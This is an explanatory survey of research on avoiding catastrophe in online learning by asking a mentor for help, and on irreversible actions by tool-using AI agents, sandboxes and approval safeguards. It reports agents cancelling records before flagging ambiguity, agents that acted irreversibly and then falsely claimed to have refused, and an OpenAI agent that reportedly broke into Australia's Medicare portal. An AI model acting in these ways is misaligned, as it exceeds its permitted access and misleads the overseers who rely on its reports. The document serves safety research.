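In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm, for the whole run. The learner never observes how risky an action was and learns only from a mentor's answers. It assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

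Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with a perfect mentor, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems if it runs long enough. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The learner can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the correct action in another, and each wrong action carries a tiny risk of catastrophe.

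Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

Asking the mentor for help is enough if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. The learner takes that action if the mentor has taken it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits the risk of each one. For example, 200 mistakes with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each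 add at most 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

As the planned run gets longer, the total risk the learner adds to the mentor's own tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help. The mentor need not be perfect, but if the mentor has a 5% risk of catastrophe, the learner will have about the same risk.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to learners that must also earn reward in an environment with traps and no resets. It compares the learner with a mentor that starts in the same state and then acts on its own, so a learner that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret for as long as the mentor would have stayed out of it. An easier standard would compare the learner only with what the mentor would do from the learner's current state. A learner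 already in a trap could then have no further regret, since nothing the mentor did there would help.

Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of a million rounds that need help | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 10% |
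|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ rounds |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ rounds |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² rounds |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² rounds |

The learner needs so much help because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions, as the 2025 paper notes.

The learner must also measure similarity perfectly, which is hard when a small difference matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray that becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm, so the learner would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The same problem arises with computer commands, since a one-character change to a file path can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one.

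All these results assume that the true environment or mentor policy belongs to a set specified in advance. UK AISI's research agenda calls for an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds even if the environment contains traps and matches none of the learner's hypotheses. The agenda suggests password-guessing games as a test.

### Agents that use tools

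Users can often notice and ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that failures are different when a model can act, because the effects persist after the conversation and an early irreversible action limits how far it can be corrected later.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them. Reading a file changes nothing, and renaming one is easy to undo. Cancelling a flight is harder to undo, since the agent can book another but may have to pay more. Sending a confidential email can't be undone, because the recipient can't be made to forget it. The paper proves that once an agent has taken one of the last two kinds of action by mistake, no improvement to the model can remove the harm. A better model may avoid the mistake, but the harm from making it shrinks only if the operator changes the tools or postpones the irreversible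 steps.

A *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system in which the agent works, is one such change. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the operator can discard the copy and start again. This restores the resets that most learning algorithms rely on, so a conservative learner could explore there much more freely. But discarding the copy can't undo an email that was really sent, and an imitation of the outside world may omit the situation that causes trouble. Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet new situations after deployment.

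The operator can require human approval for actions that must take effect outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 100 are irreversible. If a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others, people review 293 actions a week, and five irreversible ones go through without review.

Approving an action is also a weaker safeguard than choosing one. The mentors in the theorems choose the action themselves, while a reviewer judges the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never have stumbled into it themselves.

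The operator has to identify irreversible actions before they happen, and the tool's name is often not enough to identify them. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a reversibility score that can depend on the current state of the system. An action that is reversible only under certain conditions, such as a purchase with a refund deadline, scores zero once those conditions lapse. Actions with side effects outside the system always score zero. If an action can be only partly remedied, the remaining loss limits its score, so when compensation leaves a loss weighted at 20%, the score is at most 0.8.

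A learner could also discover through experience which states are irreversible. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid such states, and to ask for help if they entered one. Their example is a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm can't retrieve the object, but a person can, so the robot can make this mistake and learn from it. This wouldn't work for a leaked secret, because no one can take it back.

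Agents don't reliably stop when they should. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one condition, the request was for an irreversible cancellation, and in 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B acted, it mentioned the other matching record only after cancelling. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

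The harm may also come from an action that seems unrelated to the task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) described the agent's task as health research. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). Returning to an earlier model could not have undone the access.

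Some actions are irreversible only because of how the tool works. If a delete command moves files to an archive for 30 days, the operator can undo any mistaken deletion noticed within that time, even if neither the agent nor a reviewer recognised the danger beforehand. The operator could let a conservative learner explore with such tools, counting the loss from each recovery against its budget. A person would then be required to choose any actions that a delay could not make reversible.
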